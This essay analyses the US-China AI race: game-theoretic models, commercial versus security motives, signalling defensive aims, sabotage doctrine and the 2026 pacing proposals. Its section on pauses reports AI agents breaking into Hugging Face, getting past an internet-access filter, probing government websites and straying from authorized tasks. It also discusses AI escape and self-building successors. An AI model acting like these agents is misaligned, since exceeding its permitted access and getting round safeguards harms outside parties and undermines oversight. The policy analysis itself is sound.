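None of these published models includes doubt about whether a rival wants safety or dominance. Abraham and colleagues give both countries the same information and the same view of the stakes. Katzke and Futerman assume that both states put their own security first, and Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same level of enmity. All these models may make mutual restraint look easier than it would be for two governments that suspect each other's motives.

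Countries may also value winning the race differently. If China expects to benefit mostly by spreading AI through its economy, it would lose less by coming second. Suppose that in RAND's model the gain from accelerating alone is 2 for the United States but only 0.5 for China, and the shared cost is 1. China would hold back if it thought the chance of American restraint was above 50 percent. But the United States would accelerate whatever China did, so China would accelerate too. Someone in Washington who saw only China's behavior could conclude that China had wanted to race from the start.

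Abraham and colleagues assume that governments direct their companies. But two governments could agree to go slowly while several companies in each country kept competing for customers. The model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which danger increases with the number of teams, may describe that situation better than any two-player game.

Governments are also made up of people and agencies with different aims. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president has to think about the next election, which may reward choices that hurt the country in the long run. The Commerce Department and the Pentagon have already disagreed about which Chinese companies are safe to sell to. These divisions make a country's promises less reliable, and in the illustration that doubt could push the chance of restraint below 2/3.

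The models also assume a clear end to the race, but nobody knows when it will end. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race ends when one team builds AI, but a country that came second could still finish its own system and cause the disaster that the winner had avoided. Uncertainty about the date can help, because cooperation tends to collapse when players know which round will be the last. Neither has a reason to hold back in that round, so neither has a reason to hold back in the one before, and so on to the beginning. But uncertainty also lets governments reach very different conclusions from the same evidence. A government that thinks superintelligence is decades away may let its companies release better AI models every few months, while a rival that expects it within two years sees those releases as an attempt to build it first.

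## Does security or ordinary technological progress drive the developers?

In the United States, private companies build the most capable AI and pay for most of it themselves. If they would build it just as fast without competition from China, national security is not the main driver of the race, even if officials are sincerely motivated by it.

Scholars of the Cold War had a similar problem in explaining why states kept building weapons. Buzan and Herring (1998) call the whole set of pressures that shape armed forces the "arms dynamic", and they develop two models of it. In the action-reaction model, a state arms because a rival does. In the domestic structure model, it arms because people inside the country benefit, such as manufacturers, military services and politicians. A third explanation is that technology improves, and weapons with it, whether or not anyone feels threatened. Buzan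 had relied more on technology in a 1987 textbook. According to a review, the 1998 book, *The Arms Dynamic in World Politics*, tries to avoid that technological determinism.

If American AI developers are reacting to China, a foreign threat would have prompted them to start, they would speed up when Chinese labs gain on them, and they would find it very hard to stop while China carries on. If domestic interests matter most, money would predict what the companies build and ask of the government better than Chinese progress would. The companies would cite China when it helped their case and sell to China when that paid better. If the technology would advance anyway, several companies and countries would reach similar results at about the same time, even when their governments are on good terms.

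Technological progress can't fully explain why developers build frontier AI. A frontier model costs so much that nobody builds one just because it has become possible. Someone has to expect a large profit or want AGI very much.

### Whom did the founders want to beat?

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, seven years before China released its national AI plan. They often described their aim as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else, a scientific ambition that didn't involve a foreign enemy. Google bought the company in 2014.

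OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to benefit humanity without needing to make money. That May, Sam Altman had emailed Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be good if "someone other than Google" got there first. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against the company. Altman's reasoning was the same as in the national security case for racing, except that the feared winner was an American company. OpenAI's 2018 charter promised to stop competing with and start helping any careful project with similar values that came close to building AGI first, and it did not require that project to be American.

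Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace left to found Anthropic. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. The founders hoped to show that a careful company could succeed commercially, so that its competitors would have to become careful too. Anthropic has the clearest national security motive of the three companies. But Amodei gave this account five years after the founding, and the founders had been alarmed by the pace of an American developer.

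The action-reaction model therefore fits the developers well if we replace states with companies. OpenAI reacted to Google, and Anthropic reacted to OpenAI. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google merged its two main AI laboratories to compete. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the race to AGI is between "predominantly US-headquartered companies".

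The American government became interested later. According to Transformer, American fears of losing an AI race began in 2017, when China published its plan. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, called for a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The first broad chip controls came in October 2022, so the government was already treating AI as a security matter before ChatGPT was released a month later. But senior officials became much more worried about AGI after ChatGPT, by which time all three companies had been working toward it for years.

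### What the money shows

OpenAI's annualized revenue was $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). Axios, relying on unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion in September 2026. Anthropic's was more than $65 billion at the end of July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, about 0.3 percent of that revenue even if the Pentagon had paid it all in one year. This may help explain how the company could afford to refuse the Pentagon's terms.

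As of their first-quarter earnings, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). That was 77 percent more than in 2025. It is also about 13 times the nearest equivalent in the latest Pentagon request, $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in 2027, which Congress may never provide.

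The two figures cover different things. Capital spending includes buildings, chips and equipment for all of the companies' businesses, so some of it pays for ordinary cloud computing and Amazon's warehouses. It leaves out most salaries. The Pentagon figure is mainly for drones and other autonomous systems, and leaves out AI elsewhere in the defense budget and in classified programs. The Pentagon has requested much less for spending it labels as AI, roughly $800 million for 2021 and $1.8 billion for 2024, according to Transformer. These differences make the comparison imprecise, but they are too small to make the military the main source of money for frontier AI.

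The companies are also spending far more than outspending China would require. Chan estimates that Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, more than Alibaba plans to invest over three years. For 2026, the four companies plan to spend about 41 times Alibaba's annual average, so even ten Chinese companies of Alibaba's size would spend only a quarter as much. The American companies might be trying to secure a very large lead over China, but each has a more immediate reason to spend, which is that the other three are spending too.

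However, today's sales don't explain all of this investment. The reported revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic add up to about $135 billion a year, less than a fifth of what the four companies plan to spend. The four companies' data centers have other customers and will last for years, but investors must still be expecting much larger revenues later. Some may be betting on AGI. AGI would probably be the most valuable product ever sold, so it is hard to separate the desire for profit from the ambition to build AGI.

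Chinese developers also have commercial motives. According to The Cipher Brief, Z.AI gets more than 60 percent of its revenue from installing AI for businesses, and its competitor MiniMax gets about 70 percent from selling access to its models abroad. Alibaba published its Qwen models to attract customers to its cloud service. Companies in both countries are building similar technology for similar reasons, which is consistent with the technology advancing even without the rivalry.

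Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, suggests how to tell commercial AGI from AGI a state would build for itself. A commercial system is made for broad use, is timed to product launches and quarterly earnings, and is subject to regulators and public opinion. A state's system would be secret, built for reliability and control, and timed to the state's missions. By these criteria, the leading developers are commercial. But a model built for sale could still become a weapon, because state programs, Max adds, can take over commercial advances through hiring, copying and espionage.

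### What made OpenAI and Anthropic slow down?

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The pause covered reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards) meant to prepare models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until August 28. The company began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3.

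Anthropic had experienced similar but less severe incidents. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted external tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

In late September, OpenAI said it would also pause all other training, testing and operation of its most capable models that involved tool use. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traced the pause to an agent that got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorized tasks in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model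 after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Each time, the company said it paused for safety, after models had acted outside their limits. Neither fear of China nor fear of American competitors prevented these pauses. The companies did not wait for China to slow down first, and OpenAI announced its second pause the same week that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 (September 22).

This is only a partial test, because the pauses were short. Two weeks is about 7 percent of a seven-month lead, so OpenAI risked little by pausing. It may not have accepted a six-month delay. The companies also had selfish reasons to be careful, since a developer whose agents attack other businesses could face lawsuits and lose customers. By the time of the second pause, Senator Josh Hawley was already investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

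China matters more in the debate about a longer slowdown. Amodei wants democracies to slow down by no more than their lead, but he is worried about business as well as China. He writes that a coordinated plan would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Anthropic committed by itself only to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, which need not slow it down much. Amodei wants other companies in democratic countries to join in slowing progress itself.

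Anthropic's rules show the same concern. In February 2026 the company dropped its promise to stop developing models if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. That competitor is more likely to be OpenAI or Google than a Chinese lab, because the American companies are much closer behind.

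In an August 2026 essay quoted by Rendall and colleagues, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". A month later, he implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). But Meta had delayed its own model, so talk of a race with China did not stop it from holding back a product it thought unsafe.

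### How companies have used the China argument

*When the Chips Are Down* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim, 2026) traces how technology companies have used a supposed race with China to influence American policy. One of the four draws on the study in the article for Transformer. Its cases, on military contracts, export controls and regulation, connect what executives and their allies said in places such as newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings with what the government did. This method can show that companies often made the argument and that many of them got what they wanted, but not what the government would have done if they had kept quiet.

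Military suppliers had a financial interest in arguing that America had to counter China. Palantir and Scale AI pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget to do so. Alexandr Wang, then Scale's chief executive, told a House subcommittee that the country that put AI into its armed forces fastest would win. In January 2025, the day after attending Trump's inauguration, he ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America "Must Win the AI War". Scale received a $249 million defense deal in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The companies profited from the government's fear of China, but the military might have bought their products anyway.

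The chip controls are harder to explain by profit. Transformer, citing a report by WIRED, traces them to several officials who had worked together at a Washington research center and in the White House science office. One, Jason Matheny, had studied existential risk at Oxford. Another, Tarun Chhabra, later spoke for Anthropic in the Senate. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded both the research center and RAND. (Now called Coefficient Giving, it is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.) The controls hurt Nvidia's business in China but helped American AI labs by holding back Chinese competitors. Still, many of the people behind the controls seem to have acted more out of fear of AI than for commercial gain.

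Other companies have since pushed to loosen the chip controls. Phenomenal World (2025) argues that technology executives began looking abroad once they had earned as much as they could under hardware controls, and that the Trump administration now prioritizes exporting American chips and models. Anthropic cites the rivalry with China to defend the controls, while supporters of Nvidia's sales cite it to argue for loosening them. Companies' positions closely match what they sell, which suggests that fear of China alone does not decide them.

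The longest series of cases concerns regulation. In 2018 Zuckerberg testified in the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make the United States fall behind China. Two years earlier, while courting the Chinese government, he had jogged around Tiananmen Square. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* also finds that people with ties to the industry have been the main ones invoking an arms race since the mid-2010s, mostly to resist regulation.

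*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) finds the same habit in the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024. Industry witnesses often appealed to competition and hostility between countries. Some also linked American values with lightly regulated AI, and several senators took up the link. In 2025 OpenAI and Google used similar language in their advice on the White House's AI Action Plan. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, quotes OpenAI's warning that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030".

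That year the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The head of a technology trade group called the ban "important in the race against China", according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, and advertisements warned against letting China "get the upper hand". But the ban never became law, so the argument does not always work. The companies also do not always use it against regulation. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September 2026, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

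By 2026 the argument had spread to local disputes over data centers. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) reports a theory that Chinese propaganda partly caused American opposition to the centers. Experts told Capelouto the theory was far-fetched because Chinese state media tends to exploit existing American arguments rather than start them. A group backed by technology figures had also paid influencers to make videos presenting China as a technological threat.

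### Can a self-serving argument be true?

Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* claims that the China threat is "nothing more than a performative manipulation". The article argues that companies need an excuse for an unpopular technology, and cites a Gallup poll in which 71 percent of Americans opposed data centers near their homes. It also says that leaders who really feared a decisive race would have talked more about AI at the September summit between Trump and Xi. The summit evidence is weak, because the two governments did agree on an AI safety channel there.

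An argument can also be true even if it benefits the person who makes it. A company that sells flood insurance has an interest in warning about floods, and its warnings may still be correct, but that interest affects how much we can learn from them. If an AI company would warn about China whether or not China was dangerous, we have to judge the danger from other evidence.

Some of that evidence supports the companies. Chan works at a research institution and doubts that Beijing is trying to reach AGI, but he still told Congress to take China's technological ambitions seriously. He recommended export controls, help with building data centers and support for open models, much of which developers would also like.

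Rendall and colleagues think some advocates believe what they say and others may be exaggerating on purpose. They compare the technology industry to past groups that exaggerated foreign threats, had privileged information and stood to gain from competitive policies. AI companies know more than almost anyone else about what their models can do, so outsiders can't easily check their warnings.

It is also hard to tell a sincere advocate from an opportunist by looking at who profits. Soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that Transformer says now manages over $1.5 billion, mostly invested in energy, chips and data centers. He stands to gain if the country follows his advice, but someone who really expected AGI soon would probably make the same investments.

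Even if the warnings about China are true, it doesn't follow that the United States should regulate AI less. Abiri says this conclusion also assumes that the lead gained through deregulation would last, that regulation slows companies down significantly, and that the extra speed would make the country safer overall. He rejects all three assumptions. He argues that the lead wouldn't last, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months. Advocates could reply that a small lead is easy to lose, so every month counts. He disputes that regulation slows companies down significantly, arguing that good rules can help innovation, but much of the research he cites is about environmental regulation and may not apply to AI.

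His objection to the third assumption is the most convincing. He argues that without oversight, a country becomes more vulnerable to cyberattacks and biological weapons, and companies may deploy systems nobody can control. The attack on Hugging Face is a small example, because the agents that broke in were American.

### How the story can create the race

In a trust dilemma, a false belief that a rival is racing can start a race. If American companies convince Washington that Beijing is racing, Washington has a reason to speed up, and Beijing's response then seems to confirm their claim.

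Nvidia designed a less powerful chip, the H800, to comply with American export controls, and DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) presents DeepSeek's models as an example of Chinese developers learning to innovate with less computing power.

When DeepSeek's R1 appeared in January 2025, Senator Chuck Schumer told his colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, compare the reaction with that of 1957, when Americans took a Soviet satellite as proof that they were falling behind. R1 prompted new calls for deregulation. US chip controls, meant to hold China back, had helped shape a model that Americans took as a reason to go faster. DeepSeek would probably have built strong models without the controls, and perhaps better ones,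 since the shortage of chips still limits Chinese labs.

The fear may persist even if the United States pulls further ahead. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would let the country slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Chinese models had lagged behind American ones all year, yet Americans kept hearing that China was catching up. Qian thinks people mistake China's ambitions for achievements, its resources for useful capabilities and a few examples for the whole picture. If so, the United States is reacting to a rival, as the action-reaction model predicts, but partly because it overestimates that rival.

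China's response could also extend beyond AI. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which harsher American controls lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. He and Heeks, who reviewed the literature on an "AI cold war", found critics who similarly argue that militarization reinforces itself. Fear of losing can also weaken safety standards. Hegseth has said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment".

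The evidence does not yet show a complete cycle. American controls made China's chip program more urgent, and Mythos led Beijing to press its companies for an equivalent. But these were responses to American actions, and China might have responded the same way if no American company had ever talked about a race. China also has not yet started an all-out race to AGI. The story of a race has made one more likely, but other factors have too.

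### If the rivalry ended

Suppose the United States and China settled their differences tomorrow and each believed the other. Much of the race would continue.

| Part of the race | What would still support it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Training better models | Competition for customers; the ambition to build AGI | Continues at nearly the same speed |
| Building data centers | Demand for AI and cloud computing | Continues, with less political help against local opposition |
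| Military AI | Other adversaries, such as Russia | Continues more slowly |
| Chip controls on China | Little | Mostly ends |
| Secrecy | Trade secrets; fear of criminals and other states | Shrinks |
| Resistance to regulation | The cost of complying | Continues with a weaker argument |

Of these, chip controls depend most on the rivalry. Without the rivalry, Nvidia could sell its best chips to Chinese labs, which would then compete harder with American ones. Some American companies might respond by working faster, so ending the rivalry could speed up AI development for a time.

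Secrecy in AI development is only partly due to rivalry between countries. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training methods, citing competition as well as safety. Without the international rivalry, companies would still hide such details from one another, but governments would have less reason to classify research or restrict which foreigners could take part in it.

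Companies would still oppose rules that cost them money, but they would lose the argument about China, which works on both parties. Samm Sacks, who studies technology in the United States and China, told Transformer that there is an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Without that argument, Congress could more easily require every American developer to slow down at the same time. Some companies say they would like to slow down but fear their competitors, and they would have less reason to object to such a requirement.

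## Can a leading state show that its aims are defensive?

China learns nothing from an American statement that the United States wants only safety, even if the statement is true, because a government that wanted dominance would say the same thing. Such a statement is easy to make and might persuade China to relax. To be believed, the United States has to do something that a state seeking dominance would be unwilling to do.

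A signal can require a large sacrifice and still fail this test. The figures below are invented. Suppose a leading state, whatever its motives, gains 2 if its rival believes its aims are defensive, because the rival would then slow down and stop planning sabotage.

| Signal | Cost to a security-seeking state | Cost to a dominance-seeking state | Who would pay it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A speech | 0 | 0 | Both |
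| A short delay in training a model | 1 | 1 | Both |
| Inspections that leak few secrets | 1 | 4 | Only the security-seeking state |
| Inspections that leak many secrets | 3 | 6 | Neither |

A state seeking dominance has more to lose from inspections than one with defensive aims, because it would have to give up whatever it was hiding. But if inspectors would learn too many secrets, even a state with defensive aims will refuse them, so refusal is no longer evidence that a state seeks dominance.

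A rival can also learn only about the current government from a signal, not about the next one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is particularly plausible when a state cannot or will not commit in advance not to use AGI for domination. Steps that would take a later government years to undo are therefore more reassuring than gestures. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might help countries make binding commitments, though each country would have to trust the system that enforced them.

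### Accepting inspection

Inspectors could look for a large, undeclared project and check whether a data center was doing what its owner had declared. If they found no undeclared project and no false declarations, that would be strong evidence against a secret bid for superintelligence, but weaker evidence about how the owner meant to use its declared models.

An inspection meant to show that a state's aims are defensive can also reveal how a model works, how well its owner guards it and which power lines its data center depends on. A government may reasonably fear that this information would help someone steal the model or sabotage the data center.

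Inspectors could reduce the risk of exposing secrets by checking less. They might count chips and measure electricity use without seeing any code, which would detect a giant training run but not a better algorithm. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI could help to monitor arms control agreements. An AI inspector could in principle examine a rival's records, answer a few agreed questions and then be erased, so that no person saw the secrets. However, both governments would have to be sure that nobody had tampered with the inspector, which is hard to establish when either of them could have built it.

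### Limiting the size of the lead

A leading state could promise to limit its lead, for example by slowing training runs or easing chip controls when the gap grew too wide. Such a promise would help reveal its motive, because a state that wants a margin of safety may need only a modest lead, while a state that wants to disarm its rivals would have to give up that goal.

A limit on the size of the lead has to take effect before the lead becomes decisive, because after that the leader could abandon the limit and no other state could stop it. If a lead of a few months were enough for domination, as some advocates of racing believe, a promise to stay only a few months ahead would not reassure other states.

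The leader takes a risk too, because it may misjudge the gap. If it thinks it is seven months ahead but its rival secretly has a better model, it could slow down when it is already behind. A limit on the lead therefore depends on some inspection of the trailing state as well as the leader.

### Sharing safety research and defensive tools

Publishing research on how to control AI is probably worth doing, even though it reveals little about a state's aims. An ambitious state would publish too, because it doesn't want its rival's AI to escape either.

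Reporting flaws in a rival's software is more revealing, because a country gives up a possible means of attack with each report. In the earlier example of a program with ten flaws, a country with a powerful new model could expect to find about seven that its rival had missed. If it reported only four of them, the rival would be safer but could not tell whether the country was keeping three others. The signal is therefore strongest when a country reports flaws that would plainly be valuable in an attack, such as ones in the control systems of a power grid.

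Handing over the model that found the flaws would be more convincing still, but much riskier, since the rival could use it to attack American networks. Even safety research can strengthen a rival, because armies also want AI that reliably follows orders.

### Giving up military uses

In a 1990 joint statement that Katzke and Futerman cite, the United States and the Soviet Union aimed to remove the incentives for a nuclear first strike by giving priority to weapons that could survive one. Chinese strategists have a related idea, "asymmetric strategic stability", which relies on the powers remaining vulnerable to each other. If Chinese leaders think this way, a promise to leave their submarines and mobile missiles alone might reassure them more than a promise about the size of the AI lead.

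A leading state could promise not to use AI to track a rival's nuclear weapons or break into the systems that command them. This could signal defensive aims, since those are the capabilities a state seeking dominance would most need. But the promise is hard to check, because sensors that follow ordinary warships can also follow missile submarines, and an operator can give a model a new task in an afternoon. The state might also want to keep the capabilities for use against another nuclear power.

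Trump and Xi's November agreement to keep humans involved in major military operations could prevent an accidental war. But it isn't evidence of peaceful intentions, because a leader bent on conquest would also want to give the orders.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A rival that doubts the leader's aims are defensive may try to stop the leader. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, bases its strategy on this possibility. Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, and Schmidt and Wang had urged Washington to compete harder with China. The paper argues that if one state bids for sole dominance through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project. It calls the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

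Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival has a reason to act against a superintelligence project whether or not its owner can keep control of it. An owner that kept control could dominate everyone else, and one that lost control would put everyone in danger. The rival could start by spying, then covertly corrupt a training run or hack a data center's power supply, and bomb the site if all else failed. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already close to a standoff based on such threats, since data centers are easy to disrupt. To make it more stable, they want states to spell out in advance how they would escalate, and to build the largest data centers away from cities.

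A major advantage of this approach is that neither side needs to know the other's intentions. A state can tolerate an ambitious rival if it knows it could halt that rival's project in time. A leading state could therefore reassure others by leaving its data centers vulnerable to sabotage, and would alarm them by moving its computers somewhere protected, such as under a mountain.

But the saboteur has to detect the bid first. Satellite photographs don't show better algorithms, and the last stage may be short if AI is doing the research. The proposal's answer is that such a project would still need enormous data centers and a large staff, and that great powers are good at spying on both. This is fairly convincing for today's companies, whose security is poor, but it will be less convincing if they improve their security, as nearly everyone who worries about Chinese theft wants them to.

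It is also unclear what counts as a bid for dominance. A run that trains a better chatbot may also be a step toward superintelligence. A rival that strikes too early starts a conflict over a commercial product, but if it waits for proof, it may act too late. The likeliest threshold in the proposal is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research on their own and each generation builds a better one. Companies are approaching that point gradually. Claude already writes more than 80 percent of the code in Anthropic's systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), while Amodei says that today's AI cannot yet build its successor without people. A government could draw the line almost anywhere between AI that writes most of the code and AI that builds its successor alone. Defenders of the proposal can reply that nuclear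 deterrence also worked without exact red lines, although the superpowers did know what counted as a nuclear attack.

The most serious objection is that sabotage could lead to war. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that a saboteur would begin with the mildest measures and that both sides would understand the next steps. Katzke and Futerman explain that a rival might risk an attack with cyber, conventional or even tactical nuclear weapons because it expected both sides' fear of a full nuclear exchange to keep the conflict limited. The leader might not see the attack as limited, particularly if it thought it was months from building a system that would decide the contest. A leader that expected sabotage would also have a reason to speed up its work or disable the saboteur first.

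Under nuclear deterrence, a state faces retaliation if it attacks, but under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, it would be punished for building advanced AI, before it had harmed anyone. The state building the AI and the state punishing it could both honestly call their actions defensive, yet each would look like the aggressor to the other.

### When would a trailing state attack?

Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash examined the risk of preventive attacks over advanced AI in a 2025 paper for RAND. In the usual reasoning about preventive war, a state is most likely to attack when it expects a large and lasting loss of power, thinks an attack would prevent that loss or delay it for a long time, believes it can withstand retaliation, and sees no better alternative.

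Most of this fits into one comparison. Let L be what the trailing state would lose if its rival came to dominate it, and C the cost of attacking, including retaliation. If an attack would lower the chance of domination from q to r, the state gains by attacking when:

(q − r) × L > C

Suppose a rival state's loss from being dominated (L) is 100, its loss from attacking the leader (C) is 15, and an attack would cut the chance of domination by a third. If the rival puts that chance at 60 percent, an attack lowers it to 40 percent. That reduction is worth 20, which is more than C, so the rival attacks. If the leader has reassured the rival and it puts the chance at 30 percent, the same attack is worth only 10, so the rival holds back even if the leader has not made its buildings any harder to attack.

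Belief in a decisive advantage is so dangerous because it raises both q and L in the formula. Doubts about whether an attack would work reduce the incentive to attack. The victim might rebuild in a safer place and race harder than before. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq put far more effort into a secret weapons program. The engineers, the designs and probably copies of the models would also survive an attack on American data centers.

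Katzke and Futerman point out that a finished superintelligence would not give its owner a decisive advantage if another state could still deter that owner. A state that believes a rival would gain such an advantage must therefore attack before the project is complete. The pressure to attack is greatest near completion, when the leader is likely to be most secretive. A state that thinks it can still catch up has less reason to attack.

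### Amodei's plan as a signal

The 2026 proposals for slowing AI down were mostly about safety, but they would also give rivals some evidence of American aims. Employees of frontier developers supported an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", from which Amodei's September essay appears to take its title. Such a letter can show Beijing that people inside the companies are worried, but it cannot commit the companies to anything, let alone the American government.

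Amodei set out three steps. First, developers would give outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, the kind of ongoing access that employees have, so they could check training methods as well as finished models, and report incidents. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

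He calls the evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down. That may be true for an American regulator, but a Chinese official would be relying on an American group's account of an American company, and would learn nothing about secret government projects. To reassure Beijing, the evaluators would have to include people it trusted, perhaps from third countries, which would also give those countries a role. Kumari (2026) warns in *AI slow down* that third countries could lose influence over the rules if the two powers set the pace by themselves.

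On November 30 Amodei published his second *Pacing the Frontier* essay, with five principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and pacing in general. The speed limit is the most specific. Anthropic already waits 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier in research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Even if training took no time, models could then build their successors only about four to six times a year.

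A law like that would be a much better signal than a company's promise, because Congress would have to debate and repeal it openly. If rivals could check that American companies were obeying it, the law would also give them more warning of a sudden leap, and so less reason to strike early.

Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei considers this very substantial, since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that lead over Chinese models. But the company says it is using the time partly to protect the model's weights, which would also help preserve the lead, so an ambitious developer might have done the same.

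Amodei has not said that he would accept parity. He still thinks a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence outright, thinks the plan is too weak. A ban that applied to the United States would be stronger evidence of defensive aims, because it would rule out the decisive lead.

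### Too hostile to China, or too kind?

Amodei's September essay called a Chinese lead a grave danger. Lorenzo Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, objected in a letter to The Straits Times that China could hardly be expected to negotiate after such a description. His letter, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, cites a study in which negative portrayals of an adversary made the public more resistant to cooperating against common threats, though he admits that the study was not about leaders. He would rather stress what both countries stand to lose, as the Cold War talks on limiting strategic arms did.

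Chinese state media gave him some support. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that China Daily called the plan a coordinated effort "to blunt China's AI advance" and compared it to a club that drafts its rules before announcing the guest list. But the newspaper also wanted the two countries to cooperate where neither could manage the consequences alone, and it welcomed the planned talks on AI safety. The hostile language may have made Amodei's plan harder for Beijing to accept, but it did not stop the governments from talking. Milder words alone might not have changed much, because Chinese officials could also point to the export controls, which Amodei wants to keep.

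The opposite complaint is that the plan helps China. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) says a country can win by owning the open models that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first, and he thinks the plan threatens both. Nobody can recall an open model after its release, so requiring someone to stay in charge of each model would discourage American companies from releasing open models. Meanwhile, people had downloaded China's Qwen three billion times in six months.

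Leavy is right that slowing down could reduce American influence, especially in developing countries. But that influence is different from protection against attack, and a government could protect open models below the frontier while limiting the most dangerous ones. The loss of influence is also part of what would make restraint informative, because China would have no reason to infer anything from a slowdown that took nothing from the United States. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on what China does in return, and Bauschard complains that Amodei's argument leaves out how China would react to the overwhelming American advantage he wants.

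### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the two sides agreed, during Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States that month, to meet again in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

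Bessent gave more detail in November. He expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The two sides would also be able to warn each other promptly of serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

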